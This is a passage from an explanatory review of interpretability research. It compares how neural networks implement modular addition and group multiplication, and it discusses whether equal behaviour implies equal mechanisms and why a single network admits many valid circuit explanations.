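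|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor depends on how far apart a and b are. On an ordinary clock face, with modulus 12 and frequency 1, these pairs all sum to 8:

| Pair | Correct logit, clock | Correct logit, pizza |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 and 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 and 6 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 7 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, which carries no information about the sum. Other frequencies help because they put the same two numbers in different positions. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a fixed-attention network's embeddings, accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4% in that network and 100% in one with normal attention.

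Their main test measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same a − b, as a fraction of its overall variation. The score is 0 if the logit depends only on a − b. It was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the one with normal attention. After they isolated a single circle in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance of its logits and the clock formula about 75%.

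This test uses only outputs. Zhong and colleagues define the pizza algorithm by its output pattern rather than by a particular circuit, because several circuits can produce the factor that depends on a − b. A clock network and a pizza network therefore have different output distributions even if they use the same frequencies and give the same top answers, so they are not an example of equal outputs with different insides.

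The researchers mixed normal and fixed attention in varying proportions to see how architecture affects whether a network learns the pizza or the clock algorithm. Networks with little normal attention mostly learned the pizza, with a sharp change to mostly learning the clock as the share of normal attention increased. Wider networks needed a larger share to learn the clock. Some networks may be hybrids that use one circle for each algorithm. These results cover only networks with nearly perfect circles in their embeddings, which made up 34% of the one-layer transformers.

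### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one procedure. They model this procedure on the Chinese remainder theorem, which is about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

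A neuron can detect a remainder with a wave. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it has the same value at all multiples of 6. Numbers that share a remainder when divided by 6 form a coset. Modulo 67, the wave repeats about every 6.09 numbers, and its values at 0, 6 and 12 are 1, 0.996 and 0.982. McCracken and colleagues use the term "approximate coset" for a set of numbers to which a neuron responds almost equally.

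In their procedure, the network uses a few random frequencies. For each frequency, its neurons pick out approximate cosets that contain the answer, and the answer is where these sets overlap most. The number of frequencies needs to grow only logarithmically with the modulus. For modulus 59, their bound implies that four random frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the right answer's logit exceeds every other logit by more than a tenth of its own value. For modulus 10,000, eight frequencies are enough.

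The evidence comes from transformers of both kinds and fully connected networks, with one to four layers and many training settings. First-layer neurons closely matched a sum of two waves of the same frequency, one in a and one in b. Replacing neurons with fitted waves left accuracy at 100% in a large share of the settings. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. With modulus 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

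The procedure doesn't specify how a network turns waves in a and b into a wave in a + b, which is where the clock and the pizza differ. It also doesn't fit networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding. The number of frequencies they use is about half the modulus, far more than its logarithm, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

The approximate coset also adds less than it seems to. Its definition sets no useful limit on size and even allows a coset to include every number. The proof that neurons are active only on approximate cosets applies to any neuron whose weights form a wave, as the researchers acknowledge. So the support for their account comes from the fitted waves and the number of frequencies. In an appendix, they place the procedure at the "computational" level of the neuroscientist David Marr's scheme, which concerns the problem a system solves and not the method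 it uses. That is a weaker claim than the word "algorithm" in their title suggests.

### The shape of the hidden layer

Many of the same researchers returned to the dispute in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and studied the inputs to each group's ReLUs. If every neuron's wave in a has the same phase as its wave in b, these inputs form a disc, made up of the pizza algorithm's midpoints. If the phases are independent, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps a and b separate. Under the same assumptions, the clock algorithm's circle cannot appear at this stage.

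They downloaded a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had trained and found a disc there too. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance within a frequency group. Across 703 networks of each design, neurons had nearly the same distribution of phases whether attention was normal or fixed. Only fully connected networks that received the two embeddings side by side, rather than added together, formed a torus.

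The two kinds of attention still differ in some ways. Zhong and colleagues' second test compares how a logit responds to small changes in each input's embedding. On that test, the distributions for normal and fixed attention were 0.77 apart, compared with 1.35 for the two fully connected designs. With normal attention, some neurons also received a wave in a + b, so the attention layer already did part of the multiplication.

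Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose that all four designs compute the same map from a torus to a circle, but through different intermediate steps. This map is addition written in terms of angles, so any network that starts with a and b on circles and correctly ends with their sum on a circle must compute it. The disc is a more informative finding because correct answers alone don't imply it.

### Matrices or cosets

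A similar dispute concerns S₅, the group of reorderings of five objects. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks multiply matrices and take a trace. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the same architecture and task but found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers.

In their account, the network tests whether the product ab belongs to various cosets. One coset contains all the reorderings that send object 1 to position 5, and there are 25 of this kind. A neuron for this coset adds a value for a to a value for b, and the two cancel when ab is in the coset. A nonzero sum is therefore evidence against every answer in the coset.

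The two accounts differ over the intermediate variables but can predict the same logits, so the logits can't distinguish them. In the standard representation, the logit of c depends on how many objects c and ab send to the same position. That number is also how many of the 25 cosets contain both c and ab.

Stander and colleagues found that most neurons had almost constant values on the cosets of some subgroup, which the matrix account doesn't predict. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which keeps the negative sums that ReLU discards. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, as one would expect if the network only has to distinguish zero sums from nonzero ones.

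In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that explains both sets of observations. The neurons use a set of vectors that the representation's matrices permute. For the standard representation, these can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A neuron's input weights belong to one irreducible representation, and they are constant on cosets because all the matrices in a coset send a given vector to the same place. Wu and colleagues prove that weights with both properties must come from such a set of vectors.

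This also helps explain why networks learn the standard representation more often than standard-sign. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for standard and ten for standard-sign. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so standard needs 25 neurons and standard-sign needs 100.

To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned each into a program that proves a lower bound on a network's accuracy without trying every input. For 45 of 100 networks trained on S₅, the program based on their own account proved an accuracy of at least 95%. The program based on the coset account proved no useful bound for any of the networks, though a better proof based on that account might exist. In many of the networks where their own account failed, some pairs of vectors were missing or the neurons didn't fit together as the account requires. All the networks they examined still matched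 the older descriptions of individual neurons, so two networks can have neurons of the same type and combine them differently.

Theory supports part of this picture. For their squaring networks, He and colleagues prove that each neuron's weights approach the form uᵀρ(g)v, where u and v are fixed vectors. Each neuron therefore uses one number computed from the matrix ρ(g) rather than the whole matrix. Wu and colleagues' neurons also have this form, but the theorem doesn't require the matrices to rearrange a small set of vectors, so it doesn't imply that the networks use cosets.

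### Stating the level

Much of the disagreement disappears once each claim names its level. The table compares perfectly accurate networks that follow the formulas exactly.

| Level | Two clock networks, different frequencies | Clock and pizza, same frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top answers | Same | Same |
| Output distribution | Different | Different |
| Approximate remainder procedure | Same | Same |
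| Formula, apart from constants | Same | Different |

Zhong and colleagues' claim that networks learn different algorithms is about the formula, while McCracken and colleagues' claim of universality is about the remainder procedure, so both can be true. The remaining empirical question is whether trained networks follow the clock formula as closely as Zhong and colleagues thought.

Universality would be too easy to defend if any level of description counted, because all correct networks match a sufficiently abstract description, such as "adds modulo n". A shared description is informative only if a correct network could fail to match it. The remainder procedure passes this test, because a network could instead add a and b as ordinary numbers and subtract n whenever the result is at least n, without using waves. The networks without circular embeddings that Zhong and colleagues set aside would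 be a more demanding test, since they arose from ordinary training.

An abstract description can also be used to predict how training will go. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, describe networks only by the subspace their embeddings occupy, which leaves open whether the networks use matrices or cosets. For S₅, they calculated before training that the smallest subspaces suited to the task, of which there are two, have 16 of the 120 available dimensions. Restricting the embeddings to one of these cut the median time to reach 95% test accuracy from 64,050 steps to 150. They also proved that if the embeddings carry only the sign of each permutation, accuracy cannot exceed 1 in 60, whatever the later layers do.

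Matching a network to a detailed algorithm can also become trivial if the translation τ is unrestricted. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak conditions, for any network and any algorithm, some translation matches the two. They tested this with interchange interventions, which replace the activations for one variable with those from another input. Using nonlinear translations, they matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for choosing the right name to complete a sentence, and every intervention had the predicted effect.

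Allowing only linear translations avoids this result, but it assumes that networks store variables linearly, which may be false. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They found that simpler translations were enough as training progressed, so the complexity needed may show more about a network than whether a translation exists.

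## Different mechanisms behind equal behaviour

A clock network and a pizza network give the same top answers but different probabilities, so comparing those probabilities can distinguish them. A stronger claim is that two networks can behave identically and still work differently. This could mean that such pairs are possible, that ordinary training produces them, or that no behavioural test could distinguish them. Simple constructions prove that such pairs are possible, but most of the evidence about trained networks concerns equal accuracy, which is much weaker than equal behaviour.

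### A machine that looks up its answers

The best-known example is a thought experiment in Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) about a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. People can type only finitely many strings of sentences in that time, so a large team of programmers could in principle list every conversation in which one party always responds sensibly. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the person replies with C, the machine finds those that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

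The machine has a sensible reply to anything a person might type, but Block argues that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He claims only that some kinds of processing are not intelligent, whatever behaviour they produce. On his view, not every internal difference matters, since Martians who behaved like us but processed information differently would still be intelligent.

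*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his memorising machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows its lack of intelligence. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) calls memorisation the best argument against such tests, but a paper by the same writer argues that no memorising machine could pass the Turing test. Size is an obvious difficulty. If a person could choose among just 1,000 sentences at each of 30 turns, the machine would need replies for 10⁹⁰ sequences, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

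However the dispute about intelligence is settled, one system could look up the same replies that another works out. But a real network has a limited number of weights and can't store a table of every answer to a large enough set of questions, so its behaviour and size together can rule out a pure lookup table.

### Two small systems with the same outputs

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. One system is a recurrent network, in which four units feed back into one another. Each unit is either on or off. At every step, a unit switches on if an odd number of the other three are on, and otherwise switches off. The units are noisy and follow this rule 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time.

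The input is the state of unit 1, and the output is the state of the same unit two steps later. Without noise, the two are equal. To see why, write "on" as 1 and "off" as 0, and add modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. After one step, units 2, 3 and 4 hold

x₁ + x₃ + x₄, x₁ + x₂ + x₄ and x₁ + x₂ + x₃.

Unit 1 then adds these. The total contains x₁ three times and each of the others twice, so it equals x₁. With noise, the output is wrong whenever an odd number of the four computations go wrong, and it matches the input 57.8% of the time.

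The other system is a chain without feedback. Unit 2 copies unit 1, unit 3 copies unit 2, and each copy is correct with probability 69.7%. The input is again unit 1, and the output is unit 3 two steps later. The output matches the input if both copies are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of

0.697² + 0.303² = 0.578.

The recurrent network and the chain have the same output distribution from all 16 starting states, so someone who can only set the input and read the output two steps later can never tell which system it is. But after one step, unit 2 depends on three other units in the recurrent network and only on unit 1 in the chain. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials, even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time. Recording all four units reaches the same odds in about four trials.

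Measuring after a different number of steps would also distinguish the systems. After one step, the chance of being on can differ by 48 percentage points between unit 1 of the recurrent network and unit 2 of the chain. After three steps, with unit 4 as the chain's output, it can still differ by 7 points. The pair shows that one kind of behavioural test can be completely uninformative, but not that every behavioural test would be.

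He, Wu and colleagues also prove that for any such recurrent network and any chosen delay, a feed-forward network with a separate copy of all the units for each step has the same outputs at that delay. This is an exact version of the "unfolding argument" from consciousness research, which *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) describes as a challenge to theories that tie consciousness to causal structure. One of these, integrated information theory, uses a quantity that is positive for some systems with feedback and zero for any feed-forward system. This quantity is 0.28 bits for the four-unit network and zero for the chain. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) adds that two systems can have the same whole-system state transitions and still differ in integrated information, because their components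 interact differently.

Whether an unfolded network has a different mechanism from the recurrent network depends on the level of description. It computes the same intermediate quantities in the same order, but uses different units at each step. The chain differs from the recurrent network in both its units and its intermediate quantities.

### Counting the parts that carry an answer

Hand-built examples don't show what training produces. He, Wu and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track whether the number of 1s seen so far in a string of bits was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy on the 64 possible six-bit strings. The researchers then used interchange interventions to find the smallest number of hidden units that carried the running answer.

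For example, suppose a network reads 110 in one run and 100 in another, the "donor" run. The researchers copy the activations of some hidden units from the donor run into the first run, which then continues with 010. Without the copying, the network should output "odd" for the full input, 110010. If the copied units carry the running answer, it should instead output "even", as if it had read 100010.

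A set's success rate is the share of tests in which the output matches the donor's version. The circuit size is the number of units in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 90%, ten networks had a circuit size of two, nineteen had a size of three and one had a size of four.

The counts need careful interpretation because the two starting strings have the same answer in half of the 512 tests, so even copying nothing succeeds about half the time. The researchers also scored an answer drawn at random from the network's probabilities instead of its top answer, so a network that is less confident after an intervention scores lower even if its top answer is right. Networks with equal accuracy can still differ in confidence, which could explain some of the variation in circuit size.

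The same paper applies the method to six language models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. One is OpenAI's original, and the other five share a training recipe but have different seeds. The task is indirect-object identification, in which a model should complete a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The donor prompt repeats Mary's name, so its answer is "John". The intervention copies the outputs of some heads at the last token from the donor prompt, and succeeds if the model then prefers the donor's answer.

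The tests covered every head and every pair of heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts, as well as all subsets of each model's 14 most influential heads. The last two columns give the number of heads needed at each threshold.

| Model | Accuracy | Success of best pair | Success of best three | Heads at 90% | Heads at 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
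| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

At the 90% threshold, each of the five seeds needs two heads, while OpenAI's model needs three. Besides its seed, that model's differences from the others include its training recipe and how it scales attention scores. At 95%, some seeds need two heads and others need three. But three of the counts at 90% are fragile, because raising the threshold to 91% would add a head for OpenAI's model and for seeds 49 and 343.

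Measured circuit size can also change back and forth during training. Over the second half of seed 21's training, the success rate of its best pair varied between 93.7% and 96.3%, so its circuit size at the 95% threshold went from two to three and back to two. Its accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2% throughout. It would be misleading to say that the network changed its mechanism twice.

The success rates are more informative than the counts. The best pair succeeds less than half the time in OpenAI's model and more than 90% of the time in every seed model, a difference that doesn't depend on the exact threshold. The seed models look rather alike. In each, the best pair consists of one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10, counting from zero. The head numbers differ between seed models, but the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. So these results are better evidence of internal differences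 between differently trained models than between seeds.

Another experiment tests factual recall in three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. For a prompt such as "The capital of France is", the smallest sets of heads that carry the answer have the following sizes at a threshold of 90%.

| Parameters | Heads in the model | Heads needed | Success of the set found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 336 | 3 | 97.3% |
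| 1.5 billion | 336 | 2 | 97.4% |
| 3 billion | 576 | 3 | 98.3% |

These counts are more reliable because the sets are well above the threshold, and the counts are the same at 95%. All three models are at least 99.9% accurate, but accuracy here only means preferring the right capital to one particular wrong one, so the models could still give quite different probabilities. There is also only one model of each size, so we can't separate the effect of size from that of the seed.

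Two heads in one model could do the same work as three in another, so a different number of heads doesn't imply a different algorithm. Sun and Toneva consider comparisons of single circuits ill-defined because circuits and interpretations don't match one to one.

### Equal accuracy on bracket strings

Networks trained on brackets can be equally accurate yet work quite differently inside. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied strings such as "[()]", in which brackets of different types must close in the right order. The textbook method keeps a stack, a list of the brackets still open. A transformer might plausibly do something similar by attending to the last open bracket.

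Wen and colleagues study two-layer transformers that predict brackets and whose first layer passes on only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. They prove that, under some further conditions, such a transformer can predict perfectly at every length only if the vectors that matched brackets add to the second layer's attention output sum to zero. In "[()", for instance, the contributions of "(" and ")" cancel and leave that of "[", which the later computation can use to identify "]" as the correct closing bracket. Even a transformer that attends equally to all earlier tokens can do this, although its attention pattern reveals nothing about the brackets.

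They then trained ordinary two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, from 40 random seeds. All predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy on strings like the training ones. To compare two networks' attention patterns on a test string, the researchers summed the squared differences between them. The average was 2.20 for networks with information about token positions and 2.27 for those without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. The matrices M that can change a head's queries and keys don't change its attention pattern, so they can't explain this variation. But the average was only 0.24 in networks with the restricted first layer, so variation between seeds depends heavily on the design.

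Networks with different attention patterns may still use the same algorithm, since many patterns let matched brackets cancel. The networks also may not have computed the same function. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, their accuracy was far from perfect. Among networks with the restricted first layer, accuracy tended to be lower when matched brackets cancelled less completely. Adding a training penalty that encouraged cancellation improved accuracy. Testing on longer strings therefore revealed an internal difference that the original test had not.

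*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* gives another example, with 270 networks that learned either a nesting rule or a counting rule and were all at least 99% accurate on ordinary strings. On strings where the two rules disagree, the networks formed a nesting cluster, a counting cluster and a small third cluster that accepted any string starting with an opening bracket. That shortcut would misclassify half the invalid strings in the training data, so the networks in the third cluster must have used it only on unfamiliar strings.

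The researchers could often predict which rule a network would follow from its attention on ordinary strings alone. Some heads marked the positions at which a string had so far closed more brackets than it had opened, and networks with such heads usually followed the nesting rule. Yet interventions showed that some of these heads worked against the rule they predicted. Networks that follow the same rule can also differ inside, because the heads were of different kinds. Of the networks that had them, 81% had heads whose attention depended on whether the string's last bracket was such a position, 9% had heads that always favoured these positions, and 8% had both.

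### One picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input on the grid. The two pictures look identical, so the networks come much closer to computing the same function than equal accuracy would guarantee.

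One network, which produces an image of a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation. The researchers converted this network into ordinary layers. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull.

Each hidden neuron's activations also form a picture. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the hidden neurons' pictures are irregular patchworks, and the symmetry appears only at the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network can make the skull open its mouth or wink, whereas such changes in the trained network distort the whole picture.

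Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained network contained the same orderly features in a different basis, as combinations of neurons. They examined the main directions of variation in each layer instead of single neurons, and also changed the weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, while the bred skull continued to vary in meaningful ways.

Symmetry also limits what a change of basis could explain. If every neuron in a layer has the same activation at mirrored points in the picture, so does any combination of those neurons, and no map could turn that layer into an asymmetric one. The skull is slightly lopsided, though, so this argument holds only approximately.

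The comparison is between breeding and gradient descent, so it doesn't show that two runs of the same training method with different seeds would differ this much. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are disorganised in a similar way. They cite GPT-3, which correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got the total wrong every time for chickens, ducks and geese. But this is a difference in behaviour, so it doesn't show what mechanisms produce equal behaviour.

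### What outputs and interventions can establish

Behaviour can rule out some mechanisms. For example, a network that accepts ")(" isn't applying the nesting rule, whatever its attention heads look like. But an experimenter can't use outputs to distinguish two mechanisms that give the same output distribution in every test the experimenter can run.

He, Wu and colleagues express this with a quantity they call information distance, D. Suppose a researcher wants to establish a claim about a network, such as "two heads are enough to carry the answer". Some mechanisms for which the claim is false are harder to distinguish from the real one than others. D is the average evidence per trial against the hardest one to rule out, when the researcher divides the trials among the available tests as well as possible.

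If D is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. For the recurrent network and the chain, D is zero when the only test is to set the input and read the output two steps later. Recording an interior unit makes it positive. A method that is wrong at most a fraction α of the time, and that is sure to confirm the claim eventually if it is true, then needs at least

log(1/α) / D

trials on average. With α = 5%, the logarithm is about 3, so a distance of 0.03 requires at least 100 trials.

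For claims about circuit size, D depends on how far the best set's success rate is from the threshold. Halving a small gap means that establishing the claim takes about four times as many interventions. In simulated tests of whether two heads are enough at a threshold of 90%, the median number of interventions was 528 for seed 21, whose best pair succeeds 96.3% of the time, and 72,728 for seed 343, whose best pair succeeds 90.5% of the time.

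Success is usually measured on a fixed batch of prompts, which can easily give the wrong answer near a threshold. When the best set in the GPT-2 models fell half a percentage point below the threshold, a batch of 100 prompts still made some set appear good enough in 38% of tests. With 2,000 prompts, the error rate was 16%.

Showing that some small set of heads is enough also takes far fewer interventions than showing that no smaller set is. For factual recall in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 100 interventions were enough to certify a set of three heads, but ruling out all 56,280 pairs took 114,148. Each certificate has an error rate of at most 5%, and finding the exact minimum number of heads requires two or three certificates. The result applies to one type of prompt and to replacements at the last token, and it doesn't identify the computation that the heads perform.

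Recording only some of a network's units may not be enough to identify its mechanism. He, Wu and colleagues analysed five-unit networks of the same noisy kind in which two units can't be recorded. A unit's fidelity is 1 if it always follows its rule and 0 if it is random. Recordings of the other three units, however long, depend only on the product of the two hidden fidelities, so hidden fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 can't be distinguished from two fidelities of about 0.57. Setting the state of one hidden unit, even once, is enough to make the recordings differ between these two cases.

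## Many valid explanations of one network

To compare the mechanisms of two networks, researchers usually search each one for a circuit and check whether the circuits match. But the usual tests often accept many different circuits within a single network. Searching two identical networks could therefore produce different circuits, so finding different circuits in two networks doesn't by itself show that the networks work differently.

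### Exhaustive search in tiny networks

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) credits Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) with the most systematic demonstration that one network can have many valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained networks on Boolean functions such as XOR, and kept the networks small enough to list and test every candidate explanation.

One strategy for explaining a network is to find a subset of it that reproduces the outputs by itself, then work out which logic gates the subset's neurons could be computing. Another is to write down a sequence of logic gates, then look for activations that carry its intermediate values and use interventions to check whether they do.

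Neither strategy gave a unique answer at any step. With the first, several circuits made no errors, and a single circuit fitted several sequences of gates. With the second, several algorithms passed the intervention test in the same network, and one algorithm could fit in more than one place. Larger networks had far more valid explanations.

Four neurons are enough to see how this happens. Suppose a network contains both of the XOR networks described earlier and averages their outputs:

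output = ½h₁ + ½h₂ + ½h₃ − h₄,

where h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a), h₃ = ReLU(a + b) and h₄ = ReLU(a + b − 1). The network answers 1 if the output is above ¼ and 0 otherwise. To test a circuit, we set the neurons outside it to zero. Of the 16 possible subsets of neurons, six give the right answer for all four inputs.

| Neurons kept | Output for 0, 0 | Output for 0, 1 | Output for 1, 0 | Output for 1, 1 |
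| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| h₁, h₂ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| h₃, h₄ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| h₁, h₂, h₄ | 0 | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| h₁, h₃, h₄ | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| h₂, h₃, h₄ | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 |

Only the two pairs are minimal, meaning that each fails if it loses a neuron. They share no neurons and suggest different algorithms. Neurons h₁ and h₂ detect "a but not b" and "b but not a", while h₃ and h₄ detect "at least one" and "both".

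Even after choosing a pair, we can't tell from normal operation whether the final step combines the two neurons with OR or XOR. The two gates differ only when both inputs are 1, and h₁ and h₂ are never active together.

### Fifteen circuits from each language model

Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was copying, so after a sequence like "A B C D … A B C", the model should predict D. The researchers grouped words into four bands by how often they occur in the training text, then drew words from one band or from all four in their natural proportions, without changing the copying rule.

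They found circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that goes through a network's connections and removes those that hardly affect the output. They ran it three times in each of the five conditions, with new words each time, giving 15 circuits per model. Overlap in the table is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
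| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In the largest model, two circuits extracted for the same task and for words from the same frequency band had an overlap of only 0.385. Changing the frequency band lowered the overlap slightly but reliably. A circuit for rare words and a circuit for common words would therefore differ greatly, but most of that difference would also appear between two circuits for the same band.

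The circuits nevertheless worked almost as well on other bands as on their own. The one notable exception was in Pythia-1.4B, where circuits for the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer words, while circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others.

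They also report that connections "specific" to one band help nearly as much on other bands, with 81% to 97% of the gain carrying over. This is weaker evidence of transfer than the percentages suggest, because the gain is the whole gap between the full circuit and the core of connections common to all five conditions. Their breakdown shows that connections found in only one condition add almost nothing. The gain therefore seems to come from the connections outside the core as a whole, many of which the other bands' circuits also contain.

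Another test didn't depend on the circuits. The researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position with the one from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the donor prompt at least 94% of the time, and donors from the same band did no better. But the researchers made each replacement at the layer where it worked best, which was late in the network (such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M). The residual stream may already contain the answer by then, so the result is better evidence of how the models store the answer than of how they find it.

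A control experiment gives the best reason to trust the overall method. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers in which the first token told the model either to copy from the prompt or to use a memorised table. In six of them, deleting attention heads impaired copying but not use of the table, and deleting MLP layers did the reverse. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for different rules, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. So the method can detect two mechanisms when they are this distinct.

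A second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, gave similar results to copying. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from the same band, and a circuit's advantage on its own band was at most 1.9 percentage points.

### Several circuits or several routes

The title *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is slightly stronger than the evidence supports. Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why circuits may vary: the search is unstable, several minimal circuits fit the same computation, or the network has several independent routes to the answer. They find direct support for the first two but leave the third open, because testing it would require deleting several circuits together.

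The four-neuron network does have independent routes. Deleting either pair leaves every answer correct, while deleting both makes the output zero for every input.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports two circuits in GPT-2 for completing "John gave a drink to" with the right name. The search for the second circuit penalized reusing connections from the first. The circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share 96, about twice as many as two random circuits of these sizes would. Each circuit chose the right name every time when all other connections were set to zero.

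Removing either circuit from GPT-2 reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly below guessing, although more than 90% of the other circuit remained. The drop is partly by design, because the search rewarded circuits whose removal had this effect. Still, it shows that a circuit that works alone may not work as a backup inside the full network, as an independent route would. It may rely on connections it shares with the removed circuit, or the rest of the network may interfere with it.

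Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested small groups of neurons on two-step questions. One question went from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. Copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from the one-step question often changed the model's preferred answer from Scar to Simba. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Among the questions where the full group changed the answer, there were two subsets with no neurons in common that each changed it on 3 of 10 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

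Such pairs existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the models were less confident, but only 4 of the 13 on which they were more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so this is only suggestive. The pattern makes sense, though, because when a model's confidence is low, a small effect from almost any of the neurons can change its answer.

Some networks may have fewer equivalent circuits than others. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, varied the design and training of small networks on Boolean tasks. Methods that encourage sparse networks were only weakly associated with unique circuits. Widening the hidden layer significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits. Simpler tasks led to a single causal pathway with more redundant circuits, so having many circuits doesn't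 imply having many pathways.

Part of the effect of width may come from how circuits are counted. If the four-neuron network had a fifth neuron that didn't affect the output, the number of perfect circuits would double from six to twelve, because each of the six could include the extra neuron or leave it out. The number of minimal circuits would still be two.

### Ways to narrow the choice

One response is to set stricter criteria. Many studies test a circuit by keeping all the outgoing connections of its components, including those the search rejected. In the Pythia models, testing this way raised the measured accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies formal statistical tests to six circuits. The circuits that researchers built into a model by hand met the ideal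 criteria, while the circuits discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

The requirements for a circuit can be too strict. If a circuit for the four-neuron network must reproduce the network's exact output and not just its answer, only the whole network qualifies, and that is no simpler than what we wanted to explain.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) focuses on stability, because swapping in equivalent examples can substantially change the circuit that a search finds. Stability removes noise from the search but doesn't guarantee that the circuit is unique. For example, a search that always returned h₁ and h₂ would be stable even though it never found the other pair.

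Intervening on more variables can settle some questions that outputs leave open. If we keep only h₁ and h₂ and force both to 1, the output is 1, so the final gate is OR, not XOR. This state never occurs in normal operation, so the two descriptions differ only in what they predict about interventions.

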